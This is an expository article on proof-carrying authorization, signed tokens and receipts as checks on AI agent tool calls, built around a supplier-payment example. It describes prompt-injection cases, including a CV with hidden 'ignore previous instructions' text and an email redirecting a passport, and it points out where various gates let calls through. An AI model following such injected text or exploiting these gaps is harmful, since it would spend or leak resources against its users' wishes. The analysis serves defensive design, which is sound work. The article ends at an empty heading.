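# Proof-carrying authorization and machine-checkable justifications for AI agent tool calls

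## Agents, tool calls and access control

Proof-carrying authorization is a form of access control in which whoever makes a request also supplies a proof that the rules permit it, and a program checks the proof before the request takes effect. The proof is a derivation in a fixed formal logic, and a machine can check each step. Computer scientists proposed the idea in the late 1990s for programs from untrusted sources and for access requests sent over a network. In 2026 researchers are applying it to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model. Agents act by calling tools, which are functions that send messages, move money or change files. As Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi note in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), giving an agent more authority makes it more useful but also increases the risks.

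Suppose Dana, a finance manager, lets an agent pay suppliers. The agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, and commitments may not exceed 2,000 EUR in total, fees included. Commitments so far come to 1,300 EUR, and each payment may carry a fee of up to 20 EUR. The agent now asks to pay 600 EUR to Aurora, a supplier on the list. Should the payment go through, and on what evidence?

### How text becomes an action

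A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around the model turns some of that text into actions by running a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this loop. The application sends the model the user's message and a description of each available tool and its arguments. When the model calls a tool, its response contains a structured block with the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a plain-text data format. The response also includes a flag showing that the model stopped to use a tool. The application's code reads the block, runs the operation and sends back the result. The model continues from there, possibly with another call, until it stops for a reason other than tool use.

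A tool call is a structured request, with a tool name and arguments, that has an effect or returns data when run. Dana's agent emits something like `pay(payee: "Aurora", amount: 600, currency: "EUR")`. No money has moved at that point, because the application, not the model, is connected to the bank. The application's code can still refuse to run the call.

Tool calls can be controlled between request and execution, but not always by the application. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of such a call after it has finished. The provider has to make any checks on those calls.

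One obvious way to check a tool call is to have a person approve it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard through which applications offer tools to models, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. Human approval also scales badly, because approving every payment would take Dana almost as much work as paying the invoices by hand.

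### Why a login does not settle the matter

Any request to a computer raises two questions, which Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, put as "Who said this?" and "Who is trusted to access this?" A login answers the first question, which is called authentication. Answering the second is called authorization. Dana's agent can log in to the payment service correctly and then request an action Dana never intended.

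Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, gives the example of an IT operations agent that orders from an outside vendor without going through procurement. Everyone knows which agent placed the order, but the order skipped the company's financial controls. A broad permission such as "may place orders" doesn't help much either, because it covers orders in general and doesn't settle whether this one is allowed. Madhira also describes an authority to place individual orders of up to 2,000 USD, with a limit of 50,000 USD per week. The twenty-sixth order of 2,000 USD in a week violates that rule, even if it is identical to the first. Checking the agent's login and the call itself would not distinguish the two, because the answer depends on the orders already placed, just as the answer for Aurora's 600 EUR depends on the 1,300 EUR already committed.

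Uchibeke (2026) writes in *Before the Tool Call* that "AI agents today have passwords but no permission slips." Uchibeke's company builds software to provide the missing authorization, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but standards bodies also treat the problem as open. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol. In February 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a concept paper asking how organizations should identify, authorize and audit agents. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since moved to collecting feedback on a rolling basis, according to the project page for *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

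### Principals, policies and the gate

Computer security has had a vocabulary for all this since the 1970s, and most of it carries over to agents unchanged.

A principal is anyone or anything that can make a statement or a request: a person, a role, a cryptographic key, a program, an agent. The definition is broad because, as Lampson and colleagues observe, a person can reach a program only through some channel, such as a keyboard, a network connection or a signed message. The payment service receives only bytes over a connection, and has to determine who is behind them. Lampson and colleagues therefore allow compound principals, such as a named person working through a remote machine, which may deserve less trust than the same person at their own desk. "The agent, acting for Dana" is a compound principal, distinct from Dana.

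A credential is a statement signed by a principal. Dana might sign one stating that the agent may make supplier payments on Dana's behalf. A policy is the set of rules that determine which calls may run, or what must stay true while they run. Dana's policy is the approved list and the 2,000 EUR cap.

The gate is the component between agent and tool that lets a call run or stops it. Security engineers call it a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set three requirements for it. It must be tamper-proof, it must run on every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two. Anderson's panel applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the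 operating system switched the confinement off whenever it worked on a user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the gate would fail the third requirement, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too large for anyone to analyse.

The requirement that the gate run every time is called complete mediation, a term from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It means that the system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. With agents, the usual danger is a second route that bypasses the gate. If Dana's agent can also run shell commands, and those commands can read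 a file containing the bank's access key, then even a perfect gate on the `pay` tool protects very little.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job, which limits the damage from a mistake. Dana's agent should have a tool that pays suppliers, and no access to payroll. The smallest set is harder to determine for an agent than for an ordinary program, because an agent's behaviour may change as it gathers information. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST asked whether policies should adapt in real time for this reason. Least privilege is also not enough on its own, because however narrowly Dana defines the permission to pay suppliers, it will cover both acceptable payments and payments that break the cap.

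The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For Dana's cap, this includes the gate, the record that puts commitments at 1,300 EUR, the keys that verify signatures, and the payment tool, which must pay 600 EUR when the call specifies 600 EUR. Lampson and colleagues wanted to keep this base small. They saw that collecting the evidence that justifies a request may mean searching databases and contacting distant servers, but that a very simple algorithm can check the evidence once it is collected. The collecting can therefore stay outside the trusted base. If it goes wrong, the system may refuse a request it should have granted, but it won't grant one it should have refused.

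Where does the language model belong? Outside, if at all possible.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The reason for keeping it outside is prompt injection. An application typically joins its own instructions and some untrusted content into a single prompt, and an attacker who controls the content can write instructions into it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant never has access to the recruiter's system. An invoice could carry hidden instructions to Dana's agent in the same way.

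The article's title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which data typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it by using queries that keep commands and data separate, whatever the data contains. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text in the prompt. Training a model to favour the real instructions, or marking the untrusted parts, makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

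The phrase "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a story he calls nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in the same directory as its billing file. The compiler collected usage statistics, so the staff had given it a licence to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

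No check failed, because the compiler did have permission to write there. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the licence and the user who had started it, and had no way to mark which one a given write relied on. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else's purpose. Dana's agent could easily become one, because its authority to pay comes from Dana, while the payee and the amount come from an invoice that someone else wrote.

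Hardy's compiler could be fixed by having each user supply an unforgeable token that both identified the output file and granted the right to write to it. A language model has no comparable fix, so David C advises developers to focus on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, instead of relying on filters that try to keep malicious text away from the model. One rule in the article is that a model reading text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. This works well for an assistant that summarizes email, but Dana's agent has to read invoices from outsiders in order to pay them. The rule would block all of its payments, so its payment calls need a separate check.

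Ciliberto and colleagues give an example of such a check. An agent is arranging a family's trip under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 EUR, including fees, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent downloads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to another address, and it issues the call to do so. The gate blocks the call because the recipient is not the approved one, without detecting that an injection took place.

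Uchibeke reports results from a live contest with a 5,000 USD bounty, in which every tool call passed through the company's gate. Attackers persuaded the model to misbehave 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. The contrast supports David C's advice, since the second result did not depend on the model resisting the attacks. However, the contrast mostly reflects the policies. A gate that refused every call would also have stopped every attack, so the second result is meaningful only alongside a measure of how much legitimate work the policy still allows.

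### What the request for Aurora should carry

When the gate receives the agent's call, it adds the requested 600 EUR to the 1,300 EUR already committed, then adds the largest possible fee, 20 EUR. The total is 1,920 EUR, which is 80 EUR below the 2,000 EUR limit. The fee matters because a request for 690 EUR would bring the total to 1,990 EUR without it but could reach 2,010 EUR with it.

The gate could do this sum itself if it had the records. In other cases it might lack the records, or the rule might be too complicated to settle on the spot. It could then require the agent to attach a justification to the request, such as a signed token from Dana, a log of earlier payments or a formal proof. It matters exactly what the justification establishes. It also matters whether Dana's company, the bank or a third party checks it, because anyone who relies on the result is trusting the checker.

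"Is this payment justified?" really contains three questions, and a good answer to one can easily pass for an answer to all of them.

Whether the call was authorized depends on whether Dana delegated supplier payments to this agent, whether that delegation is still in force, and whether someone entitled to do so put Aurora on the list. Signed statements are the natural evidence for these facts.

Whether a call keeps the stated limits depends on its consequences, which signatures don't settle. Dana's delegation could be genuine and the payment could still take commitments over 2,000 EUR. The proof must show that total commitments stay within the cap whatever fee the bank charges.

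The limits themselves may be wrong. Suppose someone forges a 600 EUR invoice from Aurora for goods that nobody ordered. The agent has its delegation, Aurora is on the list, and the total stays under 2,000 EUR. The payment satisfies every rule, and Dana's company loses 600 EUR because no rule requires the goods to have arrived. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing an agreement cannot correct its terms if they are wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a related concern in 1975, that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

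## Signed tokens and action records, and what they establish

A certificate is any data that someone presents to justify a call. Most of the certificates that developers designed for agents in 2026 are signed tokens, receipts and logs, which contain no proof in the logical sense. They provide strong evidence that Dana's agent has authority to pay suppliers, but much weaker evidence that paying Aurora 600 EUR keeps commitments under the cap.

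Signed tokens and action records depend on digital signatures. The signer runs a message and a private key through an algorithm to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both that key and the exact bytes of the message. If someone changes an amount in the message from 600 to 6,000, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed those bytes. It doesn't show that the signer was the key's owner rather than a thief with a copy, that the owner read the message, or that the message is true. If the accounts system signs a message putting commitments at 1,300 EUR when they stand at 1,700 EUR, the signature is still valid.

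### A token that grants authority

A capability token shows that an issuer granted bounded authority. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a token for each tool call an agent proposes. The agent submits the call along with a declared intent, such as "send payment". A policy engine, which is a program that computes allow or deny from the policy and the request, then checks seven conditions in order:

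1. The agent is not in the sandbox, where the system confines agents after repeated anomalies.
2. The tool corresponds to a capability in the policy's catalog.
3. Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have an acceptable origin.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for every prerequisite capability in the same session.
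7. The new token would not complete a combination of powers that the policy forbids.

If all seven hold, the engine signs a token. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must already hold a token for reading the balance. Just before the call reaches the tool, a separate gateway checks the token's signature, expiry, revocation status and remaining budget. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the action and resource match.

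The trust score can penalize a minor mistake heavily. It starts at 0.8, each refusal or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes one percent of the remaining gap to 1. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money. A single refusal lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes in a row before it can send money. An agent would incur this penalty just for not reading the balance first.

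None of the token's thirteen fields records the payee or the amount, and its "budget" counts calls, not money. Taken alone, a token issued for a 600 EUR payment to Aurora would equally fit a payment of 6,000 EUR to someone else. This may not matter much within AgentCap, because the wrapper that requests the token also forwards the call, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao count the wrapper as trusted. But a bank that received only the token could not tell from it which payment was authorized.

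The declared intent is weak evidence too, since the model supplies it. It will be "send payment" whether the model is following the user's instructions or hidden instructions in an invoice. The origin check is a better defence because the system tracks which values came from trusted sources, such as the user's instruction, and rejects a protected argument that appears only in untrusted text.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 33.23% to zero on AgentDojo and from 11.95% to zero on InjecAgent. With the older GPT-4o, it fell from 45.63% to 5.09% and from 23.24% to 8.63%. Some of the remaining attacks sought only a text reply, which a gate on tool calls can't stop. The others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a field whose contents it hadn't labelled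 as untrusted. The system also lowered GPT-5.4's success rate on AgentDojo tasks by 7.2 percentage points when there was no attack. These results come from single runs, with policies written by hand for the benchmark tools and attackers that did not adapt to the defence, so the zeros show only that those policies covered those attacks.

### A receipt signed before the agent acts

AgentCap's policy engine signs its own tokens, so they contain no statement from Dana. A delegation receipt does contain a statement from the user, and it shows that the user signed a particular scope before the agent acted. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026) specifies a format for such receipts. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but it is not itself a standard. Nelson presents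 it as one person's proposal in *Individual Submission*, an email asking an IETF group for feedback. The June 2026 version expires on 15 December. Nelson's company, Authproof, offers a hosted service based on the draft.

Nelson's main worry is the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent. Dana agrees to something in a chat window or by ticking a box, and the operator then writes the instructions the agent receives. If the two later disagree about what Dana authorized, the operator's logs are the only record.

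Under the draft, the operator first shows Dana those instructions, along with a proposed scope, a list of prohibitions and a time window. Dana reviews and signs them. The receipt then goes to an append-only log, which adds a timestamp and returns a confirmation. The agent may not act until the confirmation arrives. The receipt also includes a hash of the operator's instructions, a short fingerprint computed from the text, so if the operator later rewrites the instructions, their hash will no longer match the one in the receipt.

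Each log entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so deleting or inserting an entry in the middle breaks the chain. The May version of the draft, *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), described only this protection. The June version adds that chaining does not prevent someone from discarding the most recent entries or showing different logs to different people. It recommends registering the log's fingerprints with a second, independently monitored log.

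Up to fifteen checks run before each action, covering revocation, the signature, the time window, the permitted and prohibited actions, and the fingerprint of the operator's instructions. If the receipt has the relevant optional fields, the checks also cover whether the model or the tool descriptions have changed since Dana signed. The draft makes "the Agent" responsible for running the checks, but they are worth little unless ordinary software outside the language model runs them.

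As Nelson acknowledges, a signed scope does not stop prompt injection, because a receipt that permits sending email also permits sending it to an attacker. The draft's remedy is an optional list of trusted instruction sources, such as the user and the system prompt. The verifier refuses an action whose labelled source is not on the list, but according to the pseudocode, it runs this check only when the action has a source label, so an unlabelled action passes. Labelling the source correctly is the hard part, because a model that read Dana's request and a poisoned invoice in the same prompt can't reliably report which one led to the payment.

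### A record of what the gate decided

Tokens and receipts exist before the call. The gate produces the action record, which shows the decision the gate recorded. The Open Agent Passport, the specification Uchibeke tested in the bounty contest, produces an action record for every call.

The passport is a signed credential that lists an agent's capabilities and limits. A "policy pack" contains the rules for one kind of action, such as refusing any refund above the per-transaction limit. A hook in the agent's software intercepts each call and waits for the gate's decision. The gate checks that the passport is active and includes the capability the call needs, that a policy pack exists for that capability, and that the passport's identity verification level is high enough. Then it tests the call's arguments against each rule in the pack. If the passport or the pack is missing, it refuses the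 call. Whether it allows or refuses a call, the gate signs a record of the agent, tool, arguments, decision and time. The median decision took 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, not counting the network trip.

The contest produced 4,437 such decisions in 1,151 sessions. Its main result, that none of 879 attack attempts succeeded, looks weaker given the policy. The strictest tier gave the agent zero capabilities and a limit of 0 USD, so it allowed no payments. The gate in the permissive tier allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it.

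Another limitation affects Dana's cap. The sample passport in Uchibeke's paper has a per-transaction limit of 5,000 USD and a daily cap of 25,000 USD. The published algorithm checks each call using only the call's arguments and the passport. It keeps no record of earlier payments, so it cannot apply the daily cap. Uchibeke acknowledges that several permitted transfers could together exceed a total limit, and plans to add running totals in the next version.

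### What "proof" means in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*

The same act can look quite different on different platforms. Publishing a file may be a shell command in one, a tool call in another and a step in a hosted session in a third, and each platform logs it in its own way. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a common certificate for all of them, which the software builds up at five checkpoints. For Aurora they would go roughly like this:

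- **Admissibility:** before any money moves, the system decides whether to allow the payment, warn, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it.
- **Opening:** it creates the record to which everything else will attach.
- **Assumptions:** it writes down what the agent relied on, such as the invoice being genuine and unpaid.
- **Approval:** it waits for Dana if the policy requires that.
- **Outcome:** it adds the result and the supporting evidence, and closes the record.

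Wang defines the certificate for an action *a* as the tuple C(a) = (E(a), Q_r(a), Q_h(a), P(a), I(a)). E is a standard description of the action, Q_r the receipts from the platform, Q_h the human approvals, P the "replay and proof state", and I the integrity material, such as hashes. The exportable "proof bundle" consists of a summary, the evidence, the results of verification checks, and a manifest containing fingerprints of the other parts.

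The title alludes to proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program arrives with a machine-checkable proof of its safety. Wang's bundle instead supports replay, in which the software recomputes the action's description, the risk result, the policy snapshot and the manifest from stored data, then reports missing evidence or any mismatch. Replay catches tampering and policies that have changed since the decision. But if the risk calculation has a bug, replay will reproduce the bug and report a match. The certificate contains no proof, derived from the rules and the facts, that a payment complies.

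Wang's own experiment illustrates the difference. The system chose the expected response in all 96 test traces, against 58.3% for a set of fixed rules. When Wang removed the integrity material, it still chose correctly every time, but the manifests were no longer stable and the share of actions with complete "proof" fell to 70.8%. In other words, the "proof" machinery protects the record of a decision and has no effect on whether the decision was right. (The perfect score itself is hard to assess, because Wang withholds the scenarios and the thresholds.)

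Still, evidence like this seems worth keeping. If a payment goes wrong, Dana's company will want to know who requested it, who owned the policy, who approved it and what the agent assumed. A formal proof that the payment stayed under the cap wouldn't show any of that. The records also cover refused and abandoned calls. A company that changes agent platforms can still read its old records, which is useful because platforms change so often now.

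The quality of the evidence depends on what each platform supplies. Wang's test traces contained about half of the platform receipts they should have had, partly because some platforms report an action only after it has happened. Wang labels such cases "observe-only". Without this label, a payment that no gate could have stopped might have a certificate much like that of a payment Dana approved in advance.

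### Tying the evidence to one payment

A genuine certificate is no use if it is for the wrong payment. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng, 2026) addresses this with EBL-Core, a set of requirements described as an "execution-boundary" profile. EBL-Core applies to one fully specified action, with no recipient or amount left to fill in later. An adjudicator takes that action together with the user's structured intent, the policies, the evidence, the context and the time, and returns a decision, a reason and a derivation of the decision.

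EBL-Core then distinguishes several things that are easily confused. A release contract ties the decision to its exact inputs but gives no authority. A grant, issued on the basis of the contract, gives authority for one use. At redemption, when the grant is used, the system checks again that the action and the conditions are unchanged. The effect is separate from redemption, because a successful redemption does not guarantee it. An audit record describes an event for later inspection, while the contract helps determine whether the event may happen.

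In the worked example, a treasury request allows a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and the agent proposes sending 7,500 to Alice, an approved recipient. If someone changes the recipient to Bob, the action's fingerprint changes and the grant no longer matches the action. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous requests to redeem the same grant succeeded.

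The derivation in EBL-Core is close to a proof, because a verifier must confirm that the profile's rules permit every inference step and that no required premise is missing. Wu and colleagues also credit *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* with a verifiable derivation. That seems generous, since Wang describes stored evidence and recomputation but gives no inference rules for checking individual steps. Even in EBL-Core, the derivation establishes only that the decision follows from the inputs. As Wu and colleagues state, it does not establish that the evidence is true, that the intent object matches what the person wanted, or that every payment passes through the gate.

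When several parties issue certificates, the recipient also has to check that all the certificates concern the same action. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026), another Internet-Draft, describes a procedure for doing this.

The verifier computes one fingerprint of the action and rejects any receipt for a different action, even a valid one. Otherwise an agent could combine Dana's approval of a 60 EUR payment with a delegation receipt for a 600 EUR payment. The company receiving the receipts should also decide which ones it requires. An earlier version of the draft let the presenter decide, so an agent with only a delegation receipt could declare that no other receipt was needed.

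Schrock also defines a record made after the action, in which the executor signs a description of the observed effect. Anyone who holds both documents can then see whether that effect matches the approved action. Schrock calls this record a claim by the executor and "not ground truth".

### What the Aurora payment still lacks

Suppose the request to pay Aurora comes with a valid AgentCap token and a valid delegation receipt, and the gate signs a record in the Open Agent Passport format. Dana's company then has good evidence that a policy engine granted one payment call, that Dana's key signed a scope covering supplier payments, and that the gate recorded "allow".

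None of this shows that the payment stays within the budget. The token permits one call of any size. The receipt's required fields include operations and resources, but no running total. A passport with a limit of 2,000 EUR per transaction allows the 600 EUR payment and would also allow a second one, which would bring commitments to 2,500 EUR before fees. To show that the payment respects the cap, someone has to supply the total already committed from a source the company trusts, add this payment and its largest possible fee, and compare the result with the cap.

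AgentCap's token doesn't identify Aurora as the payee, but the gate's record does, because it includes the call's arguments. Dana's receipt could also identify Aurora if Dana listed it as a resource. But determining whether someone entitled to approve suppliers put Aurora on the list requires deriving a conclusion from several signed statements.

Whether injected text prompted the call remains open, and even AgentCap's origin check does not reliably settle it. If the approved list counts as a trusted source, "Aurora" passes, but so does any other approved supplier that hidden text might name. An attacker can also choose the amount if the policy leaves it unprotected. If the policy protects the amount, the check also rejects honest invoices unless a trusted purchase order happens to contain the same figure, because the figure otherwise appears only in an outside document. The cap avoids this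 problem because whether commitments stay under 2,000 EUR depends on the amounts, not on who suggested them.

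## Finding a proof and checking it in proof-carrying code

Signatures can't show that a payment keeps Dana's commitments under the cap. Operating systems had a similar problem in the 1990s. The kernel, the core program that controls the machine, sometimes runs code written by a user, and a mistake in that code can corrupt everything else. The user's signature would identify who wrote the code but wouldn't show that it is safe.

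Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. A program's author attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the host's safety rules, and the host checks the proof before running the program.

Proof-carrying code is practical because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A search for a proof may try many approaches that fail, and in the logic Necula and Lee used, no algorithm can always determine whether a proof exists. Checking a finished proof only requires testing whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The producer, whom the host doesn't trust, therefore searches for the proof, using any tools it likes. The host has to trust only its own rules and a small checking program.

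### From a safety policy to a proof

The host first publishes a safety policy, which consists of a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement called the verification condition, a set of rules for proving such statements, and a precondition that describes what the host guarantees when it starts the program.

To define safety, Necula and Lee described an idealized version of a real processor, the DEC Alpha. The idealized machine tests every memory access and halts if the policy forbids it. A program is safe if it never causes such a halt. The real Alpha doesn't perform these tests, but a program proved to pass them all runs the same way without them.

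Take a three-instruction program that reads part of a network packet. The host puts the packet's address in register r1, a small storage slot in the processor, and its length in bytes in r2. It guarantees that r2 is at least 64, and also that:

for every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 ⊕ i)

Here rd(a) means that the program may read the 8-byte word at address a, and ⊕ is the processor's addition, which wraps around at 2⁶⁴. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction, so the table is best read from the bottom up.

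| Instruction | Effect | What must hold before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| `ADDQ r1, 8, r4` | puts r1 ⊕ 8 in r4 | rd(r1 ⊕ 8) |
| `LDQ r0, 0(r4)` | loads the word at address r4 into r0 | rd(r4) |
| `RET` | returns to the host | true |

This policy sets no requirements for the end of the program, so the condition for `RET` is "true". The load requires r4 to contain a readable address. Since the addition puts r1 ⊕ 8 in r4, the procedure replaces r4 with r1 ⊕ 8 in that condition. The verification condition for the whole program is that rd(r1 ⊕ 8) holds whenever the precondition holds.

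The proof sets i to 8 in the host's guarantee. Eight is at least 0, it is a multiple of 8, and it is less than r2 because r2 is at least 64. Therefore rd(r1 ⊕ 8) holds.

If the program read the word at offset 64 instead, the producer would have to prove rd(r1 ⊕ 64), which is impossible because the packet might be exactly 64 bytes long. The producer could add an instruction that skips the read when r2 equals 64. The condition would then become "if r2 ≠ 64, then rd(r1 ⊕ 64)", which follows from the precondition. Producers can add tests like this when a proof is hard to find, though they slow the program somewhat.

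In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the code producer and the host both compute the verification condition. The producer needs it to know what to prove. The host recomputes it from the code it received, so the producer can't substitute an easier statement. If the proof establishes the host's version, the host can run the code any number of times without further tests.

### The packet-filter experiment

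A packet filter is a small program that examines each incoming network packet to decide whether to pass it to an application. Filters run inside the kernel for speed, so their safety matters. Necula and Lee wrote four of them by hand in Alpha assembly language. The policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes.

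| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding one took 5 to 10 seconds, roughly 2,000 to 13,000 times as long as checking it. Part of that gap was due to a weak theorem prover, which Necula and Lee called "admittedly a toy". It sometimes could not continue until a person added a new fact about arithmetic.

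They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network, along with equivalent filters that used other safety methods. The proof-carrying filters ran about ten times faster than the standard BSD Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and tests its memory accesses as it runs. They ran about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts tests around memory operations in the compiled code. Checking the proof takes time at the start, but the TCP filter made up that time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets per second, that took about one second and 28 seconds, respectively.

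These programs were easy, though, because none of the filters contained a loop. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and Necula and Lee had to write the invariant themselves for a 39-instruction checksum routine. They considered automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. Necula doubted that proving finished programs safe in this way would scale to realistic programs, and hoped that compilers would produce the proofs along with the code.

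Proof size was also a concern, because in the worst case a proof grows exponentially with the length of the program. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), an attempt to revive proof-carrying code for eBPF, the Linux system for loading small programs into the kernel, ended because the proofs were too large. Newer systems avoid much of this problem by requiring a proof only when the kernel's own analysis fails.

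In an example from *Keel*, a program writes two pieces of data, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. If the first takes *n* bytes, the second may take at most 800 − *n*, so they always fit. The kernel's analysis loses this connection between the two lengths and determines only that each is between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that the second write might end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program. A proof of 33 steps and 852 bytes restores the connection. An untrusted solver outside the kernel finds such proofs, and a checker inside the kernel tests them. Cai and colleagues built their own checker after finding 13 bugs in an existing one. In their timing tests, 98.6% of the proofs took about 12 to 13 microseconds each to check.

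### Why tampering does no harm

Suppose an attacker intercepts the three-instruction program and changes its offset from 8 to 80. The host computes a new verification condition, rd(r1 ⊕ 80), which the old proof doesn't establish. If the attacker alters the proof instead, either a step fails or the proof no longer matches the condition. If the attacker alters both and the check still succeeds, the new program also obeys the policy, and the host can run it safely.

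The host therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether anyone has changed it. Necula and Lee expected signatures to be faster to check and much faster to produce than proofs, but objected that someone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

Tampered code that passes the check cannot violate the policy, but it can still do harm in other ways. An attacker could replace a useful filter with one that rejects every packet and attach a valid proof. Similarly, someone who intercepts the request to pay Aurora 600 EUR could replace it with a request to pay 650 EUR to another approved supplier. Commitments would reach at most 1,970 EUR, which is within the cap, so a valid proof exists and a gate that checked only proofs would let the payment run. Dana's company therefore needs both the proof that the payment stays within the cap and a signature or secure connection to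 show that the request came from Dana's agent.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof for a packet filter doesn't show that the filter is useful or why its author wrote it. It also can't cover anything the policy omits. Necula and Lee's idealized machine leaves out the processor's cache and timing, for example, so a proof wouldn't rule out a program that leaks information through its running time.

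Even a simple policy is harder to state exactly than it looks. In words, the packet-filter policy restricts reading to the packet and the scratch area, but the formula allows a filter to read any 8-byte word that starts inside the packet at a multiple of 8. In a 65-byte packet, the word at offset 64 starts at the last byte and runs seven bytes past the end. A filter that reads those seven bytes can still have a valid proof, though the read is harmless if the kernel leaves padding after each packet.

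The guarantee also depends on the host meeting its own obligations. If the kernel puts the wrong length in r2, a program with a valid proof can read memory it shouldn't. Appel and Felten (2001), who extended proof-carrying code to a wider range of security policies, included methods for reasoning about whether the host meets them. For Dana's cap, the host's obligation is to keep an accurate record of commitments so far.

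### What carries over to tool calls

Ciliberto and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents by requiring a proof with every tool call. The agent searches for the proof, and the gate works out what the agent must prove and checks the proof. They keep much of the original design, including the host's rule that the producer cannot choose the statement to be proved.

Necula's later textbook chapter on proof-carrying code uses "agent" to mean a program that a host receives and runs. Dana's agent instead sends the bank a request to pay Aurora 600 EUR. Unlike a program, the request has no instructions for a procedure to work back through. Its effects depend on the bank's software and the fee the bank charges, and Dana's company probably can't inspect either. The gate therefore needs a formal description of what the payment tool may do, and the proof is only as reliable as that description.

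Nobody knows how to write a useful verification condition for the language model itself, let alone prove it, although a model is a program and could in principle have one. The method works for packet filters because a forbidden memory access is easy to identify in the code. A model's code is mostly arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, and no operation in it corresponds to exceeding a budget. The condition would also have to cover every invoice, email and web page the model might read. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the model unexamined and require a proof about each action, so their guarantee doesn't depend on whether a hidden instruction has taken over the model.

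The kernel checks a packet filter's proof once and may then run the filter on millions of packets, but each payment changes the total, so the next payment needs a new proof. Checking should still be fast enough, since a few milliseconds hardly matter for a bank transfer. Finding a proof is the larger concern, because the agent has to do it for every call. For Dana's cap, this takes only a little arithmetic, but a contract with many interacting terms could require a substantial search.

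When an agent writes code for someone else to run, none of these adjustments is necessary. The code is an ordinary program, so the agent can attach a proof to it, as Necula and Lee did with their packet filters.

### AI systems as proof producers

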